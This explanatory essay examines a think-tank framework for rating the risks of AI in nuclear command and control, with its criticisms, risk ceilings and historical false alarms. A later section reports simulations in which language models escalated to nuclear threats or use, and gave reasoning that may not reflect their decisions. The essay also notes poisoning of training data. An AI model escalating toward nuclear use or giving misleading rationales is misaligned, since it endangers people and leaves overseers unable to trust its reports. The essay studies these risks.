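# The European Leadership Network's risk assessment framework for AI in nuclear command, control and communications

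## What is the framework, and why was it proposed?

The framework is a list of criteria for judging how dangerous it would be to use an AI system in a particular part of a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. Alice Saltini, then research coordinator of the European Leadership Network (ELN), a London think tank, proposed the framework in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023). Her criteria cover two kinds of risk. Technological risk comes from the AI model itself, for instance from how often it errs and how well people can understand its workings. Integration risk comes from where in NC3 the model is used and how much it does without human supervision.

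Saltini addressed her proposal to the P5, the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. She wanted them to assess AI systems on common criteria, agree on thresholds and keep high-risk systems out of the most sensitive parts of NC3. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons, but the P5 already meet in the NPT's review process, where they could discuss the proposal. She presented the framework as an initial concept for the P5 to develop.

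### What NC3 does

The clearest public description of NC3 is *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), a primer on the American system that the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published in July. By some estimates, American NC3 consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, described its purpose as knowing when to shoot, that the order is authentic, and when to stop.

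Early warning comes first. Ground radars track objects in flight, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket launch, and aircraft cover what these miss. Computers compare the incoming signals with preset thresholds. In the United States, at least two independent sensor systems, such as a satellite and a radar, must detect a possible attack before an alert goes to a command centre, where officers check it again.

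Decision-support software then merges the sensor data with intelligence reports. It calculates each incoming missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and time left, tracks which of the country's own forces are ready, and lays out possible responses for commanders. People make the decision, but they rely on information largely put together by software, because missiles arrive too quickly for anyone to do the calculations by hand.

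Orders have to reach missile silos, bombers and submarines even after an attack has destroyed part of the network. The US Navy broadcasts to submerged submarines from about ten very-low-frequency transmitter sites around the world, and E-6B Mercury aircraft can relay orders if the ground stations are gone. Finally, targeting means keeping databases of possible targets and matching weapons to them. Planners increasingly want targeting to be "adaptive", so that the list of targets changes as new intelligence arrives.

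Saltini and colleagues stress that these functions depend closely on one another, with warning feeding decision support and both feeding targeting. This is why, they explain, a single AI tool could improve several functions at once. The same dependence would also pass a mistake from one function to the next. Many of the systems also serve conventional forces, so AI could enter NC3 through an upgrade that nobody thought of as nuclear.

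The P5's networks also differ from one another. The American and Russian ones are vast and decades old, while China's is simpler and less constrained by Cold War hardware. A common method of assessment has to work for all of them.

### Why states want AI there

The volume of sensor data keeps growing, and AI could sort it faster than human analysts can. Leaders have little time to decide, and hypersonic vehicles could leave them even less, but faster analysis could give them more time to think. Much of the American network dates from the Cold War and needs replacing anyway, so modernisation is a chance to introduce new software. In his 2025 statement to Congress, Cotton described AI as central to modernisation but insisted that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use.

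Each of the five also worries that a rival will adopt AI first. Saltini argues that this fear could push governments to adopt systems whose reliability nobody has yet verified, even where officials understand the danger. The American, Chinese and Russian militaries are now racing to bring AI tools into nuclear command and control, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

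Outsiders cannot easily establish how far they have got. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that the United States has begun integrating cutting-edge AI into its NC3, citing Cotton's statements and the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories. The agreements are weak evidence for this because they concern research and the evaluation of models, and testing a language model on nuclear questions does not involve connecting it to a warning system. Cotton's statements are stronger evidence, but they describe plans. Most of the relevant information is classified, and in her later policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), Saltini accepts that some speculation is inevitable.

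### Rule-based AI and deep learning

NC3 systems have used a form of AI since the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union used it to plan the logistics of launch orders and to target and guide missiles, and they automated parts of early warning. This AI was rule-based, meaning that people specified in advance how the program should handle each kind of input. Such software works well in situations its designers foresaw but badly in others. Both countries found that automated warning was prone to false alarms, and both had officers check the data.

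The older technology was hardly safe, but when a rule-based program fails, an engineer can in principle find the rule that produced the bad output and rewrite it. Deep learning, the technique behind large language models and modern image recognition, produces systems with no such rule to find. Developers give a network of artificial neurons many examples, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples. A large language model may contain billions or trillions of these numbers. The trained network can handle a far wider range of tasks than any rule-based program, but for the most part nobody can explain how it got from a particular input to a particular output.

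In the brief, Saltini lists four weaknesses of such models. They hallucinate, giving false outputs with high confidence. They are opaque. They open new routes for cyberattack, such as tampering with the training data. Their behaviour can also depart from what people want. In NC3, developers would also have to rely heavily on synthetic data because they lack real nuclear attacks to train the models on.

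Saltini had already illustrated these worries in an ELN commentary of July 2023, which imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029. In the scenario, the United States relies for early warning on a deep learning model that has never missed a test launch. The model falsely reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator has no time to verify the report and trusts the system because of its record, which leads to a decision to launch a counterattack. Afterwards nobody can work out what caused the error, though some suspect a routine submarine drill combined with odd atmospheric conditions.

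The story relies on a convenient assumption, since the American requirement for a second, independent sensor exists to prevent exactly this. It still shows why a perfect record can mislead. Tests reveal how a model behaves on inputs like those in the tests, and a real crisis may look like none of them. The story also has a human in the loop, meaning a person who must take or approve the decision, but that person makes no difference. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* raises a similar concern that AI spread across the whole enterprise may give leaders false confidence in the information in front of them.

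The July commentary came close to concluding from this that deep learning should stay out of NC3 altogether. In the more discriminating November report, Saltini points out that models differ greatly even within deep learning, and that the same defect can be trivial in one use and disastrous in another. Little harm follows if nobody understands how a model chooses the best route for a message, but the harm could be enormous if nobody understands why a model recommends a strike. A verdict on "AI in NC3" as a whole is therefore of little use, and an assessor has to consider each model together with its use. This is a good argument for a new kind of assessment, whatever one thinks of the particular criteria.

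### The project behind the report

The report came out of an ELN project called "Examining the impact of artificial intelligence on strategic stability: European and P5 perspectives". The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance paid for it, and a State Department official spoke at the launch on 13 November 2023, according to the event page for the Arms Control Association's *The Risks That AI Poses for Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023). ELN states that the views are Saltini's own, but an official in Moscow or Beijing might well point out that one of the five governments funded a method meant for all five.

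ELN began by commissioning four annotated bibliographies on Chinese, French, Russian and British thinking about AI and nuclear decisions. Saltini wrote the British one herself, *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023), using official strategies, statements and work by non-governmental organisations. Much of ELN's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) draws on Russian military journals, while the French bibliography uses doctrine, speeches, academic studies and articles by serving and former officers. For the United States, Saltini read publicly available documents herself.

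Two workshops followed. At the first, the bibliographers presented their findings and the group looked for common ground. The second brought together analysts, scholars, defence practitioners and people from the private sector, with experts from all five states. It included two tabletop exercises in which players believed that an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools, and worked through possible paths towards or away from escalation.

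Saltini reports five observations from the exercises. AI added to information overload, and many players went back to traditional systems for early warning and even for data analysis. Players trusted the AI's advice more when it matched what they already believed, so someone inclined to escalate would more readily accept an aggressive recommendation. Younger players in particular showed automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Players repeatedly asked for the logic behind the AI's outputs, because they could often judge its reliability only after the crisis. They also wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data sources.

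These observations are worth little as measurements. Saltini does not say how many people played, how many of them were young, or how often anyone followed the AI's advice, and she does not reproduce the scenarios. It is also unclear what kind of AI the players had, because she describes exercises about an adversary's AI, yet most of the observations concern trust in one's own. Some players avoided the AI and others trusted it too much. Both can happen in the same group, but without numbers a reader cannot tell a pattern from a few memorable individuals. The point about age came up again at an online meeting of P5 experts in June 2024, according to *P5 Experts Roundtable*, a summary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). It may have come from the ELN exercises, so it would be unwise to count it as a second finding.

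Exercises like these are better at revealing problems than at measuring them. The call for independent verification is the best supported because it doesn't rely on a count of players, since two warning systems that depend on the same faulty data will both be wrong. The framework doesn't depend on the exercises, because Saltini does not derive any of its criteria from how the players behaved.

### From the 2023 commentary to the 2025 brief

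The framework dates from 2023, and the later texts build on it or restate the case for it. Saltini's July commentary came out on the 28th, three days before an NPT preparatory meeting opened in Vienna. It called for a moratorium on neural networks in critical NC3 systems, ideally by all nine nuclear-armed states, but gave no way to distinguish tolerable networks from intolerable ones. The November report made a first attempt at this distinction and narrowed the proposed moratorium to high-risk models in the most sensitive areas.

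The following March, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) and ELN held a panel on the report. According to VCDNP's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3* (2024), some participants objected that mapping risks gives only a snapshot. Saltini replied that the metrics can be applied to present and future uses of any AI technology. This answers the objection for the criteria, but a particular model's rating would still go out of date whenever its developers changed the model.

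*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) appeared on 6 December 2024 in the online magazine *War on the Rocks*, not with ELN. By then both writers were affiliated with the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Saltini as a non-resident expert and Yanliang Pan as a research associate. They kept the distinction between technological and integration risks and added a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. They were also noticeably less supportive of blanket exclusions of frontier AI than Saltini had been in 2023.

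The European Leadership Network also published *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies* in 2024, which is easy to confuse with its risk assessment framework for AI. The GSA framework deals with the combined effects of several technologies on NC3, and consists of guardrails and a checklist of open-ended questions.

Saltini wrote her brief of February 2025 for a seminar for the European Union and its member states. It first appeared in January as a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament*, a compendium by Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues (2025). ELN republished it on 11 February, listing her as a former policy fellow. She urges the European Union to commission research on high-risk uses and to bring AI into NPT discussions. She again argues for thresholds and a framework to set them, but does not reprint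 the detailed criteria, which are in the report of November 2023.

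## How does the framework rate an AI system?

Saltini lists five factors for technological risk and splits the fifth, reliability, into three parts. For integration risk, she sets out four tiers of impact and three levels of autonomy.

| Kind of risk | Factor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Technological | Transparency | How far people can understand how the model reaches a conclusion |
| Technological | Generalisability | How well the model adapts to different tasks, domains and methods |
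| Technological | Performance | How well the model does its tasks, as benchmarks measure it |
| Technological | Scalability | How far the model improves, or holds steady, with more data or computing power |
| Technological | Reliability: hallucination | How prone the model is to confident false outputs |
| Technological | Reliability: cyber vulnerability | How easily an attacker could change the model's behaviour |
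| Technological | Reliability: alignment | How well the model's behaviour fits human values, and how well people can control it |
| Integration | Area: low impact | Monitoring system health, optimising communication paths, training |
| Integration | Area: moderate impact | Analysing sensor data, strengthening cyber defences, logistics |
| Integration | Area: high impact | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying pre-launch activities, identifying targets |
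| Integration | Area: very high impact | Autonomous retaliation |
| Integration | Autonomy: light | The system automates one task |
| Integration | Autonomy: semi-autonomous | The system automates part of the work, but people must take the crucial decisions |
| Integration | Autonomy: full | The system decides and operates without human intervention |

Scalability fits the framework less well than the other factors. A military would install a trained model of a fixed size, and knowing that a larger version would perform better does little to help an assessor judge whether the installed one will make a mistake. The factor makes more sense as a warning that the next version may differ a lot from the one being assessed.

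The tiers do not include early warning by name. Detecting an attack means analysing sensor data, which Saltini places in the moderate tier, alongside logistics. Yet in her Taiwan scenario, a model doing this job sets off a nuclear counterattack. She places detecting launch preparations one tier higher, although it happens earlier and leaves more time for checking. She probably had more routine processing of sensor data in mind, but an assessor following the wording could place early warning in the moderate tier.

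The autonomy levels are also loosely defined. Saltini defines light automation by the number of tasks and the other two levels by human supervision, so an unsupervised system that does one task could fall at either end of the scale. The middle level is too broad. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to the national leader. The chain would count as semi-autonomous because a person still takes the crucial decision, but that person knows only what the machine has reported. Governments also have no shared definition of "human in the loop" or "human control", according to *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Two states could therefore put the same system at different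 levels in good faith.

### What the 2025 brief changed

In her February 2025 policy brief, Saltini reduced the list to three variables that affect one another: the technological attributes of the model, the scope of its role within or next to NC3, and the level of human control and redundancy. Redundancy means that separate systems do the same job, so that one failure does not bring down the whole system. The 2023 criteria did not include redundancy, even though players in the tabletop exercises had asked for independent warning systems.

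The words "or next to" matter as well, because a fault or a hacker's false data in an intelligence platform or a conventional warfare system can affect nuclear decisions. In Lin's example, an AI system has authority to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces, its leaders may mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war, even though NC3 contains no AI. Saltini was right to widen the scope, but she offers no test for how close to NC3 a system must be to count, and almost any military intelligence tool could influence a nuclear decision somehow.

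She also added a rule that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. This is the closest either text comes to a pass mark. The rule is useful because the assessor has to assume that the model will fail and then check what would still prevent a launch. Later in the same brief, she makes the rule stricter by saying that a failure must not even increase the risk of a catastrophe. No warning system could meet that standard, since any false alarm in a crisis raises the risk at least a little. The first wording is better, though it doesn't specify how many safeguards are enough.

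### Rating a satellite-image model

Suppose a state has a deep learning model that labels objects in satellite photographs. It does well in tests and performs only a narrow range of tasks. Nobody can trace why it labels a particular shape as a missile launcher, and it occasionally reports a launcher that isn't there. An attacker who tampered with its training images might make it miss real ones. Alignment matters less for this model than for a chatbot giving strategic advice.

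In its first use, the model sorts photographs for analysts who count vehicles at foreign bases. This is sensor data analysis, which has moderate impact, and it involves little automation. A mistake wastes an analyst's time or makes a count inaccurate.

If the state uses the same model in a crisis to alert commanders when mobile launchers leave their garrisons, the impact is high, because the model is now identifying pre-launch activity. The model, the photographs and perhaps even the labels have not changed. An assessor who describes the job as "image analysis" would put it in the moderate tier, while one who describes it as "spotting launch preparations" would put it in the high tier. An official who wants the system approved therefore has a reason to choose the first description. Saltini warns that opaque vision models prone to hallucination are high-risk in satellite image analysis, but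 she does not link the warning to a tier.

Suppose the model examines 1,000 photographs a day and wrongly reports launch preparations in one of every thousand. It will raise about one false alarm a day, and because real preparations are very rare, nearly every alarm will be false. A separate team then checks each alarm with a different kind of sensor and confirms one false alarm in a hundred. If the two sources of error are unrelated, a false alarm will be confirmed about once every hundred days. The second check would not change the 2023 rating, because no factor in that rating covers it. The risk does fall under the 2025 variables, and Saltini thinks such a model could be beneficial if the state also brought hallucination and cyber risks largely under control.

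Checking one AI system against another helps only if their errors are unrelated. Lin recalls a false alarm of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so an AI system combining every sensor would almost certainly have reported an attack. A second such system reading the same tape would have agreed. Both would have drawn the right conclusion from false data, without hallucinating, so a perfect score on every technological factor would not have helped.

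Saltini puts the communication-path optimiser in the low tier, however opaque it is, because a glitch would only send a message by a slower route. That is true as long as other routes exist and operators can override the software. If a fault in the optimiser could block the whole network during an attack, an order to stop might not get through, and the "low impact" rating would be badly wrong. Even this low rating depends on redundancy, which the 2023 criteria do not assess.

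### The missing arithmetic

Saltini gives no scales for the technological factors, no weights and no rule for combining them with the integration factors. She acknowledges this and writes that somebody could develop the risk profile into a scoring system. The choice of rule can reverse the result, so it should not be left for later.

An assessor might score technological risk and integration risk from 1 to 4. A very opaque, unreliable communication-path optimiser could get 4 for technological risk and 1 for integration risk, while a fairly dependable tool for spotting launch preparations could get 2 and 3. If the assessor adds the scores, the two systems tie at 5. If the assessor multiplies them, the launch-spotting tool is riskier, by 6 to 4. If only the worst score counts, the optimiser is riskier, by 4 to 3. Saltini's remark that risks depend heavily on the area of integration suggests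 that she would want the launch-spotting tool to be rated riskier, but the framework does not guarantee that rating.

Lin doubts that a single scale is possible. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- the stakes are low;
- the commercial world is pursuing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear truth to check the output against;
- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
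- some independent mechanism can prevent the worst consequences of a failure.

He calls these conditions "incommensurate" and suggests that policymakers consider how many hold. But counting is also a scoring rule that gives every condition the same weight, so the existence of a similar commercial product counts for as much as a way to stop an accidental launch.

Two of Lin's conditions, time for review and a clear truth to check against, would still improve Saltini's list. Time for review separates the analysts' use of the image model from the commanders' use better than the tiers do. As for a clear truth, somebody can eventually establish whether a shape in a photograph was a launcher, but whether its crew meant to fire is a matter of judgement. A finished method is still needed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026)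 warns that AI integration is under way while the frameworks for managing its consequences are not.

### Two doubtful assumptions

Saltini treats capability as a source of risk. She writes that models introduce new risks as they grow and perform better, and that reliability risks "grow in proportion to the technological risk". This is partly circular, since reliability is itself one of the technological factors. Taken literally, it also has the odd result that, of two image models that are otherwise alike, the one that makes fewer mistakes would get the worse rating.

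A better argument for the claim is that militaries will give bigger jobs to stronger models, and operators will check them less. A model that can handle almost any input can also go wrong in more ways than testers can cover. But these dangers come from the model's generality, its autonomy and people's trust in it, so an assessor should record them under those factors to avoid counting the same danger twice. Good performance at the job in question should lower the rating. In the 2025 brief, Saltini treats this point more sensibly by listing capability among the attributes that affect benefits as well as risks.

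Saltini also assumes that interpretability reduces performance. She writes in the brief that no current technique can make a large, complex model interpretable without some loss of performance, and gives mechanistic interpretability as an example of a technique that causes this loss. This conflates choosing a simpler model with studying a complex one. A developer who chooses a simpler model whose steps people can follow may well lose accuracy. Mechanistic interpretability, as Saltini explains in a note, means reverse-engineering a neural network to find out how it reaches its outputs. Researchers can do this to a finished network without changing it, so its performance stays the same.

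Transparency is limited by how much of the network the researchers can explain and how long it takes them. An explanation that takes a month to produce could help a government decide whether to approve a model, but it would be no use to an officer with minutes to judge an alert. "Transparency" in the framework covers both situations, and an assessor would do better to rate them separately.

### Recent evidence on the four weaknesses

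In the brief, Saltini argues that unreliability, opacity, cyber vulnerability and misalignment make current deep learning models unfit for nuclear decisions. For misalignment, she cites an earlier simulation in which one of five models gave a desire for peace as the reason for a move towards nuclear war. She adds that the experimenters used off-the-shelf models and that further training could probably change such behaviour. Two experiments from 2026 used newer language models to give advice or play leaders, which is close to "suggesting courses of action" in the high tier. They provide little evidence about image or radar models.

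In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on 151 scenarios written by experts. They varied which state the model advised and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts, and they gave every model each prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers were nuclear threats or nuclear use. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of answers.

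The more troubling result is that all five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. These figures don't measure hallucination, because the scenarios have no correct answers. Part of the variation also comes from the set-up, since Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness and shuffled the options each time. Even so, a commander would want to know that asking again might turn a conventional response into a nuclear threat, and Saltini's list has no factor for consistency. Such a factor would not be enough on its own, because Google's Gemini, the most consistent model on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

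The results look much worse in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a study from King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

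These figures are not directly comparable, because a game offers many chances to use a weapon, while each of Jensen's prompts offers one. More importantly, Payne's rules reward escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and enough territory wins the game, so a model that escalates may simply be playing well. Full strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and a model chose it only once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser but still extreme action, and a random "accident" built into the game raised that action to the top of the scale.

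The effect of deadlines is better evidence about alignment. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every time to the other models. It crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in only 17% of those games. With a deadline, it crossed the threshold in every game and won six out of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the scenarios may explain some of the change. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. But a tester who had run only the games without deadlines would have called the model cautious, so an alignment score means little without the test conditions.

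The same study also bears on opacity. The models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, but in the open-ended games GPT-5.2 repeatedly described how its position was deteriorating and then held back anyway. Payne notes that it is hard to know whether a written rationale produces a decision or only accompanies it. Readable reasoning is therefore not the same as transparency in Saltini's sense, and an assessor should not be quick to give a system credit for it.

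Neither experiment involved an attack on a model, so they don't test the claim about cyber vulnerability. There is still good reason to take the claim seriously, because a trained network has no readable rules. If somebody has tampered with the training, an inspector will not find a suspicious line of code. Opacity makes sabotage harder to detect, so opacity and cyber vulnerability should not count as unrelated factors.

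A model could do well on all four counts and still cause harm. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. All of this could happen without a false output. Saltini discusses misplaced trust in machines in both texts, but her variables include human control only as a safeguard. An assessor would also need to ask whether the people involved could exercise that control, given how much they had to read and how quickly.

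### The objection from nuclear posture

Lin's more basic objection is that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command and control apart from the state's nuclear posture, meaning its forces, command arrangements, doctrine and strategic priorities. He gives the example of missiles in fixed silos. An enemy could destroy them in a first strike, so a state that has them may plan to launch on warning, before the incoming warheads land. If it launches on a false warning, it starts a nuclear war by mistake. AI might help by resolving conflicting signals faster, or it might produce more false warnings. Either way, a state without silo missiles would have less to fear from a false warning, because it would not face the same pressure to launch at once. Lin offers this as an illustration and does not argue for scrapping the missiles.

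Saltini's two texts predate Lin's article, but both discuss posture at some length. In 2023 she suggested that a state with a no-first-use policy would want AI mostly for early warning, rapid response and accurate retaliation, while a state prepared to use nuclear weapons first might also value fast decision support. In 2025 she cited differences in doctrine as one reason the implications of AI are so hard to assess. But in both texts posture mainly helps to explain which AI systems a state will want, and is not one of the factors that determine how dangerous a system is once the state has it.

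The framework would put the same warning model in the same tier in Britain and the United States, even though their leaders could have very different amounts of time to respond to a false warning. Britain keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times, and it would survive a real attack, so the prime minister could wait before responding. An American president may have only minutes to decide whether to launch vulnerable silo missiles.

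Posture may affect the technological side too. In the experiment by Jensen and colleagues, which used otherwise identical scenarios, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of escalation answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, since states have different doctrines, and in a follow-up check a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its no-first-use policy. But if one government rated a language model by testing it as its own adviser, the rating would not carry over to another government.

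Saltini's framework could accommodate the objection with little change. She designed it so that users could modify the integration risks, and posture could become a third integration factor alongside area and autonomy. The assessor would ask how long the state's leaders could safely wait after a warning, so the same software could get different ratings in London and Washington.

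## How could a state turn the ratings into a decision?

A government that has rated an AI system on Saltini's 2023 criteria still has to approve or reject it, but the ratings have no weights or pass mark. In December 2024, Saltini and Yanliang Pan proposed a limit on the yearly probability of an accidental nuclear launch as a pass mark. Others have proposed a checklist for governments and a set of tests for the US military.

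### A ceiling on accidental launches

Saltini and Pan take their model from civil nuclear power. American regulators at first prescribed safety features, such as redundant systems, without considering how likely any given accident was. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which maps the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and calculates the probability of each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded its research on the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. By 1986 the commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation.

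A benchmark like this sets the required result and leaves the design to the operator. The commission gives the example of a skydiver's parachute, which must open above 5,000 feet, whether by rip-cord or automatic device. The approach proved useful when companies designed new kinds of reactor, because many of the prescribed features made no sense for those designs. Saltini and Pan expect the same difficulty with AI, because the technology changes quickly and nuclear-armed states are likely to use it in different ways.

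The framework suggests a general goal, that AI in command and control should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch under one in 10 million per year. The number is only an example. It is ten times stricter than the reactor benchmark, although a nuclear war would be far more than ten times worse than a reactor accident. If each of the P5 states were at that limit, their combined risk would be about one in two million per year.

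The goal and the objective can conflict. If an AI tool cut a state's risk from 50 in 10 million per year to 20, it would meet the goal but leave the state far above the ceiling. If AI raised another state's risk from 0.1 to 0.8, the risk would stay below the ceiling but the change would violate the goal. Saltini and Pan do not discuss such cases. For a single purchase, comparing the tool with the existing system is probably the better test, because the assessor only has to estimate the steps that the AI would change.

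A ceiling specifies how much risk is tolerable, so it is still more realistic than the rule in Saltini's 2025 brief that a failure of AI should never have catastrophic consequences. Every safeguard fails occasionally, so no system can meet that rule.

### A worked event tree

An event tree is a diagram that starts from one fault and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works. Saltini and Pan sketch one for a hallucinated threat report. Redundant systems may correct the data automatically. If they don't, human operators may catch the mistake by checking the source data. If the operators miss it too, the false report moves up the chain and becomes the basis for a strike recommendation.

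The framework gives no probabilities for the branches, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the AI produces a false threat report once every ten years. The redundant systems fail to catch one such report in 100, and the operators fail to catch one in 20 of those. Leaders usually hold back even then, so only one in 100 of the remaining reports leads to a launch. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk of about one in two million.

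| Design | False reports per year | Redundancy fails | Operators fail | Launch follows | Risk per year, in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Better redundancy | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Better redundancy, but operators see the same faulty data | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 5 |

The original design is at five times the ceiling, and better redundancy brings it down to half the ceiling. But if the operators see the same faulty data that fooled the redundant systems, they might miss half the false reports instead of one in 20, which would put the design back at five times the ceiling.

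The state then has to repeat the exercise for every fault that could start such a sequence, and add up the results. Hallucination might contribute 0.5 in 10 million, stray test data 0.4 and a broken chip 0.3. Each is under the ceiling, but the total of 1.2 is over it. A government would therefore have to divide the ceiling among its AI tools instead of measuring each tool against the full ceiling.

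An event tree also makes the missing weights less of a problem, because nobody has to decide in the abstract whether opacity is worse than autonomy. A model's tendency to hallucinate affects the first number in the row, redundancy and human control affect the middle two, and the area of use affects the last. Opacity counts to the extent that it stops operators from spotting mistakes.

### The false alarm of November 1979

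Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one takes the earlier failures into account. A false alarm on 9 November 1979 shows how easily an analyst could get this wrong. Screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that handles missile warning, showed an all-out Soviet attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) recounts that the warning also appeared at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and the alternate command centre. All four places were showing the same false data, so their agreement only looked like confirmation. The radar sites, which had their own data, detected no attack.

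Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, heard by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), he knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when his military assistant rang again to say that other warning systems were not reporting any launches. The independent check worked, but according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, which is longer than a president might have had to decide.

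NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the software somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. Lin and Wright both repeat the familiar story that somebody put a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

Lin claims that the alarm would have fooled an AI system too. This is right for a system that took its data from the NORAD computer, but probably too pessimistic for one with its own direct feed from the radars, which would have had strong evidence that the attack was false. An assessor therefore needs to trace where each safeguard gets its data before multiplying anything.

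A fault that nobody has put in the event tree is harder to deal with. The U.S. Space Force describes the 1979 test as a simulation of a third world war on an off-line backup system. An analyst drawing an event tree the day before would have had little reason to include a path from an off-line test to the live displays. Even afterwards, an analyst would have struggled to give the path a probability, because nobody could reproduce the fault.

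Faults were also common. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon registered an object in space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Three more false alerts followed on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980. The Pentagon blamed the June alerts on a 46-cent chip, which put the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. That makes five false alerts in about eight months, compared with one every ten years in the invented tree. None of them involved deep learning, so they are weak evidence of how often a modern model would err, but a state would have to count faults like these toward the same ceiling.

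### Can anyone estimate the probabilities?

No state has gone long enough without an accidental launch to show that the risk is below one in 10 million per year. To be 95% confident of that, a state would need about 30 million years without one. The P5 have been nuclear-armed for a combined total of about 360 years, with no known accidental launch. By the same calculation, this record shows only that the average risk for each state is probably below one in 120 per year.

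An event tree is useful mainly because it breaks one untestable number into several that people can test. About 60 trials without a miss would show, with the same confidence, that operators miss fewer than one false report in 20. Showing that a redundant system misses fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. Both tests are feasible. The operators' trials would have to use false reports that had already fooled the redundant systems, because those are the ones operators would face in practice.

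The trials would also have to resemble a real crisis, which is much harder to arrange. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association, argues that no current model or simulation can capture the complexity of the whole enterprise in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are crucial but insufficient. Tension between governments also changes the probabilities. According to Wright, officers were sceptical of the 1979 warning from the start because relations with Moscow were calm. Within months, the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan.

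Averaging over time can understate the risk. Suppose crises take up 2% of the time, and the chance that leaders would launch on an undetected false report is 0.4 during a crisis and 0.002 otherwise. The average over time is about 0.01, as in the table. Now suppose the model makes half of its false reports during crises, when its inputs look least like its training data. The chance that a launch follows an undetected false report is then about 0.2, and the total risk is 20 times the figure in the table. An assessor would do better to calculate a separate figure for crises.

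Saltini and Pan concede that probabilistic risk assessment deals poorly with human error, organisational problems and safety culture. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, the auditors of the US Congress, blamed the American warning system's shortcomings on poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers. Poor management is hard to place on any one branch of an event tree because it makes every safeguard a little worse at the same time. Saltini and Pan would therefore keep some prescribed requirements and layers of redundant safeguards, as the reactor regulators did.

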